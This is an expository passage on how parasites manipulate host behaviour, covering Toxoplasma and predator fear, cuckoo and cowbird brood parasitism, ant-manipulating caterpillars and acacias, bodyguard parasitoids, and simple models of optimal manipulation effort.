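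*Toxoplasma* still benefits a good deal from reaching a cat. Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, points out that it can mix its genes with those of another *Toxoplasma* only in a cat, and that the oocysts shed by cats reach plant-eating animals, which would not pick up cysts from meat. But a *Toxoplasma* in a rat that no cat eats may still leave descendants, whereas a fluke in an uneaten killifish leaves none. Other things being equal, selection for manipulating the host should therefore be weaker in *Toxoplasma* than in the fluke.

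### Rats and the smell of cats

Laboratory rats fear cat urine even when their ancestors have not met a cat for hundreds of generations. In *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000) studied how infection affects this fear. They placed rats in individual open-topped pens two metres square, with a different smell in each corner: the rat's own bedding, fresh woodchips and water, cat urine, and rabbit urine, which controlled for a reaction to any strange mammal. They moved the smells around between tests and filmed the rats from above through ten-hour nights. They scored the 670 hours of film without knowing which rats were infected.

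Uninfected rats strongly avoided the corner that smelled of cat. Infected rats did not, and some preferred it. The two groups responded alike to the smell of rabbit.

Earlier experiments had suggested that infected rats were less cautious. Webster had found them more active at night, which could matter because moving objects attract cats. Webster, Brunton and MacDonald, in *Effect of Toxoplasma gondii upon neophobic behaviour in wild brown rats*, tested four groups of naturally infected wild rats, two with unfamiliar food, containers and smells, and two with traps. In three of the four groups, infected rats were less wary of new things.

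Webster gives several reasons to doubt that infected rats are careless simply because they are ill. They ate no more than other rats, so they were probably not taking risks out of hunger. Other parasites in the same wild rats did not have these effects. In the outdoor colony, infected rats held the same social rank as uninfected ones and mated as often, although a sick rat should lose the competition for rank and mates. Other studies found that infection did not change how rats or mice responded to the smell of dogs, mink or foxes, none of which can host the parasite's sexual stage.

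Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific*, looked for effects of infection beyond the loss of fear of cats. The brain circuits for inborn fear, learned fear and anxiety overlap considerably, so a parasite that disrupted one might well disrupt the others. Infection turned aversion to cat odour into attraction in both mice and rats. But infected animals still learned to fear new dangers, were as anxious as uninfected ones, and had a normal sense of smell and normal learning in tasks without a threat. The parasite's cysts tended to be more common in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, than elsewhere in the brain.

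### Mice that lose their caution in general

Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, put infected male mice through a longer series of tests and found a much broader change. Infected mice explored more than uninfected mice and spent more time in the open arms of a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones. When an experimenter rested a gloved hand in the cage, infected mice quickly came over and touched it, while uninfected mice tended to avoid it or bury it in bedding.

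The team then tested how the mice responded to predators. When offered only bobcat urine, infected mice were attracted to it, as earlier studies would predict. In another arena, the mice could choose between bobcat urine, fox urine, guinea pig urine and their own bedding. Infected mice left their own bedding more readily and spent more time at the fox and guinea pig urine, but showed no particular attraction to the bobcat urine. In a third test, the researchers put an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice, outside a hiding place. Uninfected mice stayed hidden, while infected mice were more willing to go out to the rat.

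Uninfected mice investigated the bobcat urine about as much as the guinea pig urine, so the test with four smells could hardly show whether infection reduces a specific fear of bobcats. The test with the live rat is better evidence that infection reduced the fear of a predator in which *Toxoplasma* cannot breed, because the rat did frighten uninfected mice.

Mice with more cysts in their brains generally showed larger changes in behaviour, and they had higher levels of molecules that signal inflammation. Mice infected with altered parasites that formed few cysts behaved much more like uninfected mice. The team mapped the cysts in five brains and found most of them in the cortex. Their positions varied between animals, and they were not concentrated in regions that handle fear of predators. Boillat and colleagues conclude that the behaviour results mainly from the brain's immune reaction,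 not from parasites acting on particular nerve cells.

The choice of animal may explain some of the disagreement. Webster argues that rats are the better model because infected mice often become ill, while rats with healthy immune systems do not. A sick mouse could well lose its caution more widely than a healthy rat. But Vyas and colleagues found a narrow effect in mice too, so species cannot explain all of it. The number of cysts might also matter, since the more heavily infected mice in the Boillat study changed more.

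### How infection could reduce fear

Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and reward, is one proposed cause of the loss of fear. A 1985 study found 14 per cent more dopamine in infected mice, and the parasite has two genes for enzymes that make dopamine's precursor. Prandovszky, Gaskell and colleagues investigated the dopamine explanation in *The Neurotropic Parasite Toxoplasma Gondii Increases Dopamine Metabolism* (2011). Webster, one of the team, reports that infected dopamine-producing cells released 350 per cent more dopamine than uninfected cells. In a rat experiment by her group, haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks a dopamine receptor, prevented the loss of fear.

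Haloperidol also stops the parasite multiplying in cell cultures, though, so the drug may have worked by reducing the infection. Another group deleted one of the parasite's two enzyme genes and found no difference in brain dopamine between mice carrying the altered parasite and mice carrying the normal one. Other mouse studies suggest that the gene isn't needed for the behavioural changes either. Webster thinks it is too early to dismiss the idea, and cites unpublished experiments in rats. Even if extra dopamine matters, it affects so many kinds of behaviour that it would not by itself explain why a rat stops fearing cats but still fears foxes.

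A second proposal involves sex hormones and sexual behaviour. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, found that in infected rats cat odour altered activity in brain areas needed for inborn defence and activated pathways for sexual arousal. That could explain why some rats approach the smell instead of ignoring it. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction* describes experiments in which infected rodents accepted a greater risk of losing a reward, and testosterone alone had the same effect. But a greater tolerance for risk is not the same as an attraction to one kind of predator. The evidence on mating also conflicts. *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* describes infected males as more attractive to females, yet infected rats in the outdoor colony mated no more than the others.

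Inflammation is the best explanation for a general loss of caution, and for the link between cysts and behaviour. Boillat and colleagues point to *Eimeria vermiformis*, a gut parasite that also makes mice less wary of predators. It uses only one host and gains nothing when a predator eats it, which suggests that an infection can reduce fear without any adaptation for doing so. But inflammation does not easily account for an attraction to cats in rats that seem healthy. Nor does it easily explain why mice infected with low-virulence strains of *Toxoplasma* still lacked their innate aversion to cats after clearing most of the parasites (Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues, 2013). If bursting cysts keep the inflammation going, fear should return as the cysts disappear. Damage early in the infection might outlast the parasites, and Webster expects that several mechanisms act together.

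### Hyenas and wolves

Lions can host the parasite's sexual stage, and they are the leading cause of death among spotted hyenas. *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids* (Gering, Laubach and colleagues, 2021) combined blood tests on 166 hyenas in Kenya's Masai Mara with three decades of field observations. Older hyenas are more often infected and also go closer to lions, so the team analysed cubs separately and adjusted for their age in months. Eight infected cubs approached lions more closely than seven uninfected cubs did. Among 109 older hyenas, infection made no difference to how closely they approached.

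The records of deaths are also suggestive but sparse. The researchers knew the cause of death for 11 hyenas they had tested as cubs. Lions killed all five of the infected ones and one of the six uninfected ones. Among 33 hyenas of all ages, lions caused 52 per cent of deaths in infected animals and 25 per cent in uninfected ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lions rarely eat the hyenas they kill, so the parasite may gain little from a cub's boldness. Gering and colleagues suggest that blood or tissue might reach the lion during a fight, but they also consider two explanations in which the parasite did not evolve to manipulate hyenas. The boldness may be a by-product of traits that evolved to affect rodents, or a symptom of a diseased brain. Sea otters are a clearer example of such a side effect, because the parasite cannot breed in the sharks that attack them. Webster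 cites a study in which otters with moderate to severe brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* were 3.7 times as likely as uninfected otters to be attacked by sharks.

In *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022) used 26 years of records on grey wolves in Yellowstone National Park, where the cats are cougars. Infection was more common in wolves whose territories overlapped more with areas where cougars were numerous. Predicted prevalence was about 5 per cent where overlap was low and 28 per cent where it was high. Compared with uninfected wolves, infected wolves had about 11 times the odds of leaving their pack and 46 times the odds of becoming a pack leader.

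The estimate for leadership is very uncertain, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to odds more than 2,000 times as high. The researchers found no link between infection and either approaching people or the cause of death. Wolves that roam may also meet more cougar droppings, so roaming could lead to infection rather than the reverse. The models of behaviour did not adjust for overlap with cougars. It is also unclear what the parasite would gain, since leaving or leading a pack does not obviously make a wolf easier prey for a cougar.

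These studies show that infection and risk-taking sometimes go together in wild animals, which laboratory work could not establish. To find out which comes first, researchers would need to test the same animals before and after infection. Gering and colleagues could not do this because they knew each hyena's infection status only for the day they took its blood.

### People

Roughly a third of people carry *Toxoplasma*, though the share ranges from about 3 per cent in South Korea to 76 per cent in Costa Rica. *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* (Akins, Furtado and Smith, 2024) names undercooked meat and contact with soil as the main risks for infection. Most people with healthy immune systems have few or no symptoms, but the infection can be life-threatening for people with weak immune systems.

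Many studies have linked the infection to mental illness and risky behaviour. Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016), in *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, cite an analysis of 38 studies in which infected people had 2.7 times the odds of schizophrenia. Other studies reported more suicide attempts and traffic accidents, slower reactions and lower scores for novelty seeking in infected people. Flegr, Lenochova and colleagues (2011), in *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, found that infected men rated cat odour as more attractive, and infected women rated it as less attractive, than uninfected people of the same sex did. Many of these studies recruited patients or volunteers, who may differ from the general population.

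Sugden and colleagues instead used a group of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. They tested blood from 837 members at age 38, found antibodies in 28 per cent, and compared the two groups on 27 measures. Infected people did significantly worse on one memory test, but chance alone would produce about one such difference in 27 comparisons. Recent suicide attempts were also more common among infected people (eight among 236) than uninfected people (eight among 601), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

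The study is most convincing on personality, where infected and uninfected people scored nearly the same on all five traits. Its evidence on schizophrenia is much weaker, because only 24 of the people tested had the disorder. The estimated odds of schizophrenia were 1.3 times as high in infected people, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 3.1, which includes the earlier estimate of 2.7. People without usable blood tests were also more likely to have schizophrenia, so leaving them out made the number of cases even smaller. A link with schizophrenia remains possible, but a correlation could also arise if the illness changed what people ate or how they lived.

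Even a proven effect on people would not show that the parasite had evolved to manipulate them. Cats seldom eat humans, so a human is normally a dead-end host for *Toxoplasma*. Any change in human behaviour is more likely to be a side effect of the disease or a carry-over from what the parasite does in animals that cats eat.

### Whether cats eat more infected rodents

Lafferty and Morris could count the fish that birds had eaten in their study of the killifish fluke, but there is no comparable count of rats eaten by cats for *Toxoplasma*. Webster and her colleagues considered it unethical to let cats hunt infected rats, so they used cat urine instead. Infected rats are also easier to trap, which Flegr and colleagues note agrees with predation experiments on related parasites with similar life cycles. But a rat that is easier to trap may not be easier for a cat to catch, and a rat that lingers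 at a urine mark in a pen may still run from a cat.

The parasite's gain from extra predation would also depend on which animals ate the host. Boillat and colleagues argue that a general loss of fear could still be adaptive for *Toxoplasma*, because a fox or rat that eats an infected mouse catches the parasite and may pass it on. When a predator other than a cat eats its host, *Toxoplasma* therefore loses less than a worm that dies in any predator except its final host. It can still lose something if the host is a pregnant female that would have passed the parasite to her young.

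This makes it harder to tell adaptation from side effect. Under Poulin's criteria, a loss of fear confined to cats would be good evidence of adaptation because it fits the parasite's life cycle so closely. A general loss of caution would be weaker evidence, because it fits the life cycle less closely and infection can produce something similar by accident, as it does with *Eimeria*. The rat experiments suggest a loss of fear confined to cats, but the most detailed mouse study suggests a general loss of caution.

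Boillat and colleagues tested altered *Toxoplasma* parasites that lacked certain proteins. Most of the behavioural change disappeared, but so did most of the cysts, so the team could not tell whether the missing proteins or the milder infection was responsible. The evidence is clearer for the caterpillar virus, where deleting the gene *egt* linked the climbing of infected caterpillars to the virus.

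## Parasites that make the host feed, guard or raise them

*Toxoplasma* can gain when a cat eats its host, and a hairworm no longer needs its cricket once they reach water. Other parasites need the host to stay alive and keep working. A cuckoo chick, for example, will starve if its foster parents die. Birds already feed chicks, ants defend their food and crabs tend eggs, so most of these parasites only have to redirect the host's usual work to their own benefit.

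### Begging like a whole brood

Brood parasites leave their young for others to raise. The common cuckoo lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes all the warblers' eggs and chicks out of the nest. The warblers then feed the cuckoo for 17 to 20 days, compared with the 11 to 14 days they would feed their own young.

A cuckoo chick needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers, and its foster parents bring that much. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) tested whether the chick's size was enough to explain this by putting single blackbird or song thrush chicks as big as a cuckoo into warbler nests. The warblers fed these chicks less than they fed a cuckoo. A cuckoo's begging call is so rapid that it sounds like several chicks at once. When a loudspeaker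 by the nest played either cuckoo calls or the calls of a warbler brood, the warblers fed the lone blackbird or thrush as often as a cuckoo. The call apparently makes up for the cuckoo having only one open mouth to show its foster parents.

Ordinary chicks could also get more food by exaggerating, but begging uses energy and can attract predators, and a chick that takes more than its share harms siblings that carry many of the same genes. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* points out that a parasitic chick has no relatives in the nest, so it largely avoids this last drawback. But exaggeration does not work on every bird. The same study found that such calls reduced parental care in a species that the parasites seldom use as a host.

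### Rewards that change the guards

Many caterpillars of the lycaenids, a family of small butterflies, ooze a sweet fluid that ants drink. The ants drive off spiders and parasitoid wasps. Biologists had usually described this as a trade of food for defence, but Masaru Hojo began to doubt that when he watched ants around Japanese oakblue caterpillars in the wild. According to Science News' *Caterpillar treats and tricks ants by oozing spiked juice*, ants that were used to the fluid rarely, if ever, seemed to return to their colony.

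*Lycaenid Caterpillar Secretions Manipulate Attendant Ant Behavior* (Hojo, Pierce and Tsuji, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which ants walked less after drinking the caterpillar's fluid. The caterpillar has a pair of fleshy organs near its rear that it raises when threatened. Ants that had been drinking the fluid for at least three days rushed around excitedly when the organs went up, while ants that had never drunk it mostly ignored them. The drinkers also had less dopamine in their brains. Other ants also walked less when given reserpine, a drug that interferes with dopamine.

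The drug experiment supports the idea that lower dopamine makes the ants walk less, though reserpine also affects other chemical messengers. It does not explain why the ants react to the caterpillar's alarm. Ants also guard aphids for their sugary honeydew. Kudo, Aonuma and Hasegawa (2021), in *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew*, report that the honeydew contains dopamine, which makes ants protect the aphids more strongly. If both results are right, ants do not simply become better guards as their dopamine falls.

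It is also unclear whether the ants lose anything. Each ant survives and gets fluid to drink, but its colony may lose more when it stops foraging than the fluid is worth. Hojo and colleagues therefore conclude that the relationship may be parasitic unless the ants make a net gain in nutrition. They had not measured whether the ants do, and Hojo said in a Kobe University announcement that he wanted to study the benefits to the ants next.

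Some Central American acacia trees, though not parasites, also chemically bind the ants that guard them. The trees house and feed the ants, which attack grazing animals and competing plants. Most sweet foods contain sucrose, which ants digest with an enzyme called invertase. Adult workers of the acacia ant *Pseudomyrmex ferrugineus* have no working invertase, but they can digest the tree's nectar because the tree has already broken down its sucrose. In 2008 Martin Heil showed that the ants' larvae have invertase and that it stops working only when they become adults, so the ants had not simply lost an enzyme they no longer needed, as it once seemed.

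Heil and his colleagues traced the ants' loss of invertase to the tree in *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014). The nectar is rich in the protein chitinase, which quickly blocked invertase in fluid from the ants' guts. A newly emerged worker's first meal is normally nectar, which permanently disables her invertase, so she can then live only on food that the tree has digested for her. According to Yong (2013), in *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude*, Heil compared the tree to a dairy whose lactose-free milk leaves its customers unable to digest any other kind.

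No one has yet explained the chemistry. Heil told Yong that every biochemist he had asked thought it was impossible for one of these enzymes to inhibit the other. The inhibition occurred in gut fluid without living cells, which suggests a direct reaction, but another substance that accompanies the chitinase could be responsible.

The acacia's ants lose the option of leaving, but they may not be worse off. The tree needs them healthy enough to fight, and they go hungry if the tree does badly. An ant could avoid becoming dependent on the tree by eating something else first, and the biologist Corrie Moreau wondered why none do. Heil answered that nectar is the nearest food, or that nestmates feed it to the new worker. An ant that kept its invertase might also gain little as long as the tree kept producing nectar.

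### Care meant for the host's own young

The barnacle *Sacculina* gets a crab to look after its eggs. Its larva injects a clump of cells into the crab, which grows into a network of roots that spreads through the crab's blood spaces and absorbs food. Later a sac containing the parasite's reproductive organs emerges under the crab's abdomen. *Control region sequences indicate that multiple externae represent multiple infections* notes that a female crab carries her own eggs there. By then the crab is sterile and can no longer moult. Once a tiny male barnacle has fertilised the sac, the crab cares for the eggs until they hatch, according to *Infestation of parasitic rhizocephalan barnacles Sacculina beauforti*.

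Male crabs do this too, although they never normally carry eggs. An infected male's narrow abdomen widens, its claws stay small, and it waves its abdomen as a female does to release her larvae. Kajimoto, Iwasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Morphological feminization in hermit crabs (family Paguridae) induced by rhizocephalan barnacles*, measured a related change in hermit crabs. Female hermit crabs have an abdominal limb that males usually lack or have only as a stump. In one species in northern Japan, 65 of 171 males infected with one barnacle had the limb, compared with 4 of 65 uninfected males. Only 2 of 11 males with a different barnacle had it, so the change depends partly on the parasite.

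Some of this could be a side effect of castration. Male crustaceans' sexual traits depend on a hormone gland, and a male that loses the hormone tends to look more like a female. But a wider abdomen also gives the sac more room, so selection could have favoured barnacles that widen it more. The strongest sign of adaptation is that the sac grows exactly where the crab's egg-tending would benefit it. It is less certain how the barnacle influences the crab's behaviour. *Specialized structures on the border between rhizocephalan parasites* identifies places where the parasite meets the host's nervous system as possible points of control.

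Parasitoid wasps get protection from their hosts instead. One Brazilian wasp of the genus *Glyptapanteles* lays up to 80 eggs in a young caterpillar, which keeps feeding while the larvae grow inside it. The full-grown larvae bore out through its skin and spin cocoons beside it. The caterpillar then stops feeding, stays by the cocoons, spins silk over them and swings its head violently at anything that disturbs it.

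Grosman, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Parasitoid Increases Survival of Its Pupae by Inducing Hosts to Fight Predators*, divided caterpillars from the same egg batches into a group exposed to wasps and an unexposed group. This made it unlikely that the wasps had merely chosen unusual caterpillars. They then introduced a predatory stinkbug to each caterpillar. Of 19 parasitised caterpillars, 17 lashed out at the bug, compared with 1 of 20 healthy ones. In a separate test, the researchers removed the cocoons from some parasitised caterpillars, which still stayed in place, and put cocoons beside healthy caterpillars, which went on feeding and moving. The sight or smell of the cocoons evidently does not cause the change in behaviour.

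To measure what the wasp gained, the team also fixed 118 batches of cocoons to guava trees and removed the caterpillar from some of them. Wasps without a guard died about twice as often, mostly because of predators. Guards disappeared from about a quarter of the batches in the field, and the wasps in those batches fared as badly as those whose guard the team had removed. Some guards may have attracted predators that ate both the caterpillar and the cocoons.

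Every guarding caterpillar died soon after the adult wasps emerged. The review *Mind Control* states that one or two wasp larvae stay inside the caterpillar and control it, by an unknown mechanism, while their siblings form cocoons. These larvae would resemble the lancet fluke in the ant's head, which probably also sacrifices itself for its relatives.

A ladybird can survive guarding a parasite. The wasp *Dinocampus coccinellae* lays one egg in a ladybird, and the larva later forces its way out and spins a cocoon between the beetle's legs. The ladybird stays over the cocoon, partly paralysed, and its warning colours help to keep enemies away. Maure, Brodeur and colleagues (2013) report in *How much energy should manipulative parasites leave to their hosts* that wasps that are guarded for longer produce fewer eggs.

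A virus may cause the paralysis. According to *The genome sequence of a braconid wasp, Dinocampus coccinellae (Schrank, 1802)*, the wasp carries an RNA virus that multiplies in the ladybird's nervous system and temporarily paralyses the insect. Very large ladybirds occasionally recover and breed again. *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep* suggests that a guard's stillness may be a form of sleep brought on by stress. If so, the wasp would be exploiting a response the host already had, though this would not explain the caterpillar's head-swinging.

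### The cowbird mafia

The brown-headed cowbird of North America lays its eggs in the nests of more than 100 other species. Most of these hosts accept the eggs, even when they look nothing like the hosts' own. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that brood parasites might enforce acceptance by destroying the nests of birds that threw their eggs out, an idea now called the mafia hypothesis. Work on the great spotted cuckoo had found more losses in nests from which the cuckoo's egg had been removed, but no experiment had shown that the parasites caused the losses.

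Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested the idea on prothonotary warblers, small songbirds that nest in holes and accept cowbird eggs. They had mounted nest-boxes in Illinois on greased metal poles that predators could not climb, and over 95 per cent of the nests in them succeeded. In 2002 they removed cowbird eggs from 50 of these nests for another study, and only 60 per cent of those nests succeeded. Over the next four years they therefore controlled whether a cowbird egg stayed in the nest and whether cowbirds could get in. Cowbirds weigh more than twice as much as warblers, so a smaller entrance hole keeps them out.

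| Cowbird egg | Cowbird access | Nests | Clutches destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by researchers | Open throughout | 46 | 56% |
| Left in the nest | Open throughout | 32 | 6% |
| None laid | Open throughout | 72 | 20% |
| Removed by researchers | Closed after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never open | 16 | 0% |

Hoover and Robinson did not see cowbirds damage the nests, so the best evidence that cowbirds did it is that the closed nests went undamaged. Another 17 nests that cowbirds could enter also escaped damage, but warblers had begun these after the cowbirds stopped laying for the year. Nests from which the researchers removed the cowbird egg produced on average 60 per cent fewer young warblers than nests where they left it.

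Cowbirds also have a reason to destroy nests that they have not parasitised. A bird that loses its clutch usually lays again, which gives the cowbird another chance to add an egg at the right time. Biologists call this farming, and it probably explains the 20 per cent. If farming were the only cause, cowbirds should have raided nests with no cowbird egg at the same rate whether or not there had once been one. The large difference suggests retaliation, though part of it might arise because cowbirds know where they have laid and may not have noticed some of the unparasitised nests. Under either explanation, warblers were more likely to lose their clutch if the cowbird's egg was gone.

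Critics of Zahavi's idea objected that destroying the nest does nothing for the chick whose egg the host threw out. One answer is that it gives the parasite a chance to lay in the replacement nest. Hoover and Robinson followed 20 warblers that nested again after suspected cowbird raids, and cowbirds parasitised 85 per cent of the new nests, compared with 36 per cent of other warbler nests begun in the same period. Another answer is that hosts may learn. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* presents a model in which retaliation spreads if hosts can change their response after an attack, because the parasite's later chicks then benefit. The model also requires parasites to visit the same nests more than once, according to the Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*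 describes other models, in which the behaviours of hosts and parasites can rise and fall in cycles, with retaliation spreading when many hosts reject eggs.

Twenty-two years of records on dark-eyed juncos in Virginia show no sign that cowbirds retaliate when their eggs are removed. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, compared 116 junco nests from which researchers had removed cowbird eggs with 46 where the eggs stayed. The nests with eggs removed were more successful, and did about as well as 1,539 nests cowbirds had never parasitised. This was not a designed experiment, because researchers had removed the eggs when it suited other projects, and there was no comparison group with junco eggs removed. Still, disturbing the nests should, if anything, have made them more likely to fail.

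The two results are compatible if only some cowbirds retaliate. Juncos and cowbirds had shared the Virginia site only since the 1960s, and Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may be local or confined to individual females. Hoover and Robinson acknowledge that the warblers' nest-boxes were also unusually easy to find and check again. Their experiment shows that rejecting eggs can leave warblers worse off, but it does not show that warblers accept eggs to avoid retaliation, because the researchers removed the eggs themselves.

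A threat is also unlikely to work on a host that loses everything by complying. Only 5 of the 46 junco nests that kept a cowbird egg fledged a junco. By the same reasoning, retaliation should not make reed warblers accept common cuckoo eggs, since the cuckoo chick kills the whole brood anyway.

### A new queen for the same workers

An ant queen normally founds her own nest and raises her first workers herself. In a few species, a parasitic queen instead enters another species' colony, kills its queen and takes over the workers. In 2025 Keizo Takasuka and colleagues reported that queens of two species, *Lasius orientalis* and *Lasius umbratus*, get the workers to kill their own queen.

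*Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother* (Tomma, 2025) describes one invasion. Taku Shimada, an ant enthusiast, kept a *Lasius orientalis* queen overnight with *Lasius flavus* workers so that she picked up their smell. When he put her near their nest the next day, she walked in unchallenged, and some workers fed her. Hours later she found the resident queen and sprayed fluid from her abdomen onto her. Ants recognise nestmates by smell, and the workers began to attack their mother as though she were an intruder. The invader sprayed the resident queen repeatedly over 20 hours, and after four days the workers had killed their mother. They then cared for the invader, who began laying eggs about ten days later.

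At first workers of both species lived in the nest together. But with their mother dead, no new *flavus* workers hatched, and after about a year all of the roughly 3,000 workers were the invader's daughters. She no longer needed the *flavus* workers that had provisioned her.

The account is based on invasions in captive colonies. The fluid is probably formic acid, but nobody had tested whether formic acid alone provokes the attack, according to Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*. Christine Johnson, an ant biologist who was not involved, also cautioned that workers who accept a new queen will not necessarily adopt her young.

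### Why hosts rarely refuse

Refusing a parasite can harm the host, although refusal would seem to bring a great advantage that natural selection should favour. A bird that throws out strange eggs sometimes throws out its own, and Turner and colleagues cite a study in which Baltimore orioles often damaged their own eggs while removing a cowbird's.

These mistakes matter most when parasites are rare. Suppose a fraction *q* of nests contain a parasite's egg, and rejecting it saves *b* chicks. In each nest without one, a bird inclined to reject loses an average of *e* chicks through mistakes. Rejecting is worthwhile only if *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*e*. For example, let *b* be 3 and *e* be 0.2. If parasites use 5 per cent of nests, the gain is 0.15 chicks per nest and the loss is 0.19, so the bird raises more chicks by accepting every egg. If they use 20 per cent, the gain is 0.6 and the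 loss is 0.16, so rejecting is better. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, note that a bird may keep even an egg it has recognised as foreign if the risk of parasitism is low and rejection does a lot of harm.

A comparison of two Asian songbirds fits this reasoning. *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* found that magpie-robins, which cuckoos parasitise heavily, rejected about half of the unfamiliar model eggs that researchers gave them. Shamas, which cuckoos use less, rejected 23 per cent of the model eggs placed in the nest and 13 per cent of those placed beside it. But the two species could differ for many other reasons.

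Hosts may also need more time to evolve a defence. The plenary lecture *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* argues that some hosts have yet to evolve one, while others are in a stable balance of costs and benefits. Prothonotary warblers could be among those that have yet to evolve a defence. *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts* cites work in which they tended to treat eggs outside the nest cup the same way whether or not the eggs looked like their own. If they cannot tell the eggs apart, they cannot decide whether to reject the parasite's.

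It is more surprising that a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. One explanation biologists have proposed is that learning to recognise chicks would be dangerous. A young bird could learn what its eggs look like from its first clutch, because most of those eggs would be its own. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a warbler that raised one in its first brood would learn the wrong chick and reject its own from then on. It could lose every later brood that way, whereas a warbler that feeds whatever is in its nest loses only the broods that cuckoos replace.

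Insects face a similar trade-off. *Interactions between the Multicolored Asian Lady Beetle Harmonia axyridis and the Parasitoid* reports a field survey in which the ladybird wasp had parasitised between 2.3 and 6.2 per cent of the beetles. At that rate, most beetles with a burdensome defence would never need it. The *flavus* workers attack anything that smells foreign. This keeps out most intruders, and a colony that became more tolerant to save a contaminated queen would let more in.

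Selection also does little to favour resistance once a host can no longer breed. A crab that stopped tending *Sacculina*'s eggs would still be sterile, and a caterpillar that walked away from the wasp's cocoons would, as far as anyone knows, still die. Refusing would not give either host more offspring, so the behaviour could spread only if it helped relatives. Defences that keep out the barnacle's larva or kill the wasp's eggs early can spread, because they act while the host can still breed.

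### Survival without offspring

A parasite that needs its host alive usually has no reason to let it breed. Reproduction takes energy that the parasite could use and time that the host could spend on the parasite's young. Maure and colleagues suggest that parasites may castrate their hosts partly because an animal that does not reproduce often lives longer. They cite an experiment on a parasite that lengthens its host's life.

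In these cases, a host's lifespan is a poor guide to its welfare, at least if welfare includes being able to do what it would do if left alone. Whether crabs or ants have experiences that could go well or badly is a separate question. A crab infected with the barnacle *Sacculina* eats, moves about and may live for a long time, but leaves no descendants. A cuckoo's foster parent loses its own chicks, but it survives and may breed again, so it loses less than the crab. Acacia ants are well fed and their colonies reproduce, but each worker depends on a single source of food throughout its life.

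Hoover and Robinson's warblers raised more of their own young when they kept the cowbird's egg than when they lost it, but fewer than warblers whose nests cowbirds could not enter. Keeping the egg was better only because the cowbirds punished rejection.

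## How much effort a parasite should spend on manipulation

Manipulating a host can reduce a parasite's own survival or reproduction. The wasp that turns a ladybird into a guard produces fewer eggs if its cocoon is guarded for longer, and the fluke larva in an ant's head probably dies so that its relatives can reach a sheep. Poulin (1994), in *The evolution of parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, argued that such losses limit how far manipulation can evolve. Energy that a worm uses to change its host's behaviour is often not available for growth, and a small worm usually lays fewer eggs. A worm that put no energy into manipulation might seldom reach its next host, while one that put all its energy into it would arrive unable to breed. Natural selection should therefore favour an intermediate effort.

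Poulin also predicted how the best level of effort would differ between populations of one species, or between closely related species. He expected parasites to put more effort into manipulation where fewer of them share a host, where infection is more common, where the host or the parasite inside it dies sooner, where fewer parasites reach the next host without manipulation, and where each parasite produces fewer eggs. Later models support some of these predictions and complicate others.

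### One parasite alone in its host

Vickery and Poulin (2009), in *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites*, turned the trade-off into a formula. The simplest case is a single fluke larva in a fish, waiting for a bird to eat it. Three quantities matter:

- *x* is the manipulation effort, the share of its future reproduction that the larva gives up in order to manipulate. It keeps the remaining 1 − *x*.
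- *p*₀ is passive transmission, the chance that a bird eats the fish if the larva does nothing.
- *b* is the efficiency of manipulation, the amount by which each unit of effort raises that chance.

The larva's fitness, *W*, is the reproduction it has left multiplied by its chance of reaching a bird:

*W* = (1 − *x*)(*p*₀ + *bx*)

Suppose that *p*₀ is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5. A larva that spends nothing on manipulation has a fitness of 0.10. Spending 0.2 of its reproduction raises its fitness to 0.16, and spending 0.4 raises it to 0.18. Beyond 0.4, the lost eggs outweigh the better chance of transmission. Fitness falls back to 0.16 at an effort of 0.6 and to 0.10 at 0.8, the same as with no manipulation.

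The best effort for a lone parasite is (1 − *p*₀/*b*)/2, which is at most one half. If *p*₀ is zero, fitness is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when the two shares are equal. Passive transmission lowers the best effort below one half, because some of the eggs the larva gives up would have reached a bird anyway. If *p*₀ is as large as *b*, the best effort is zero.

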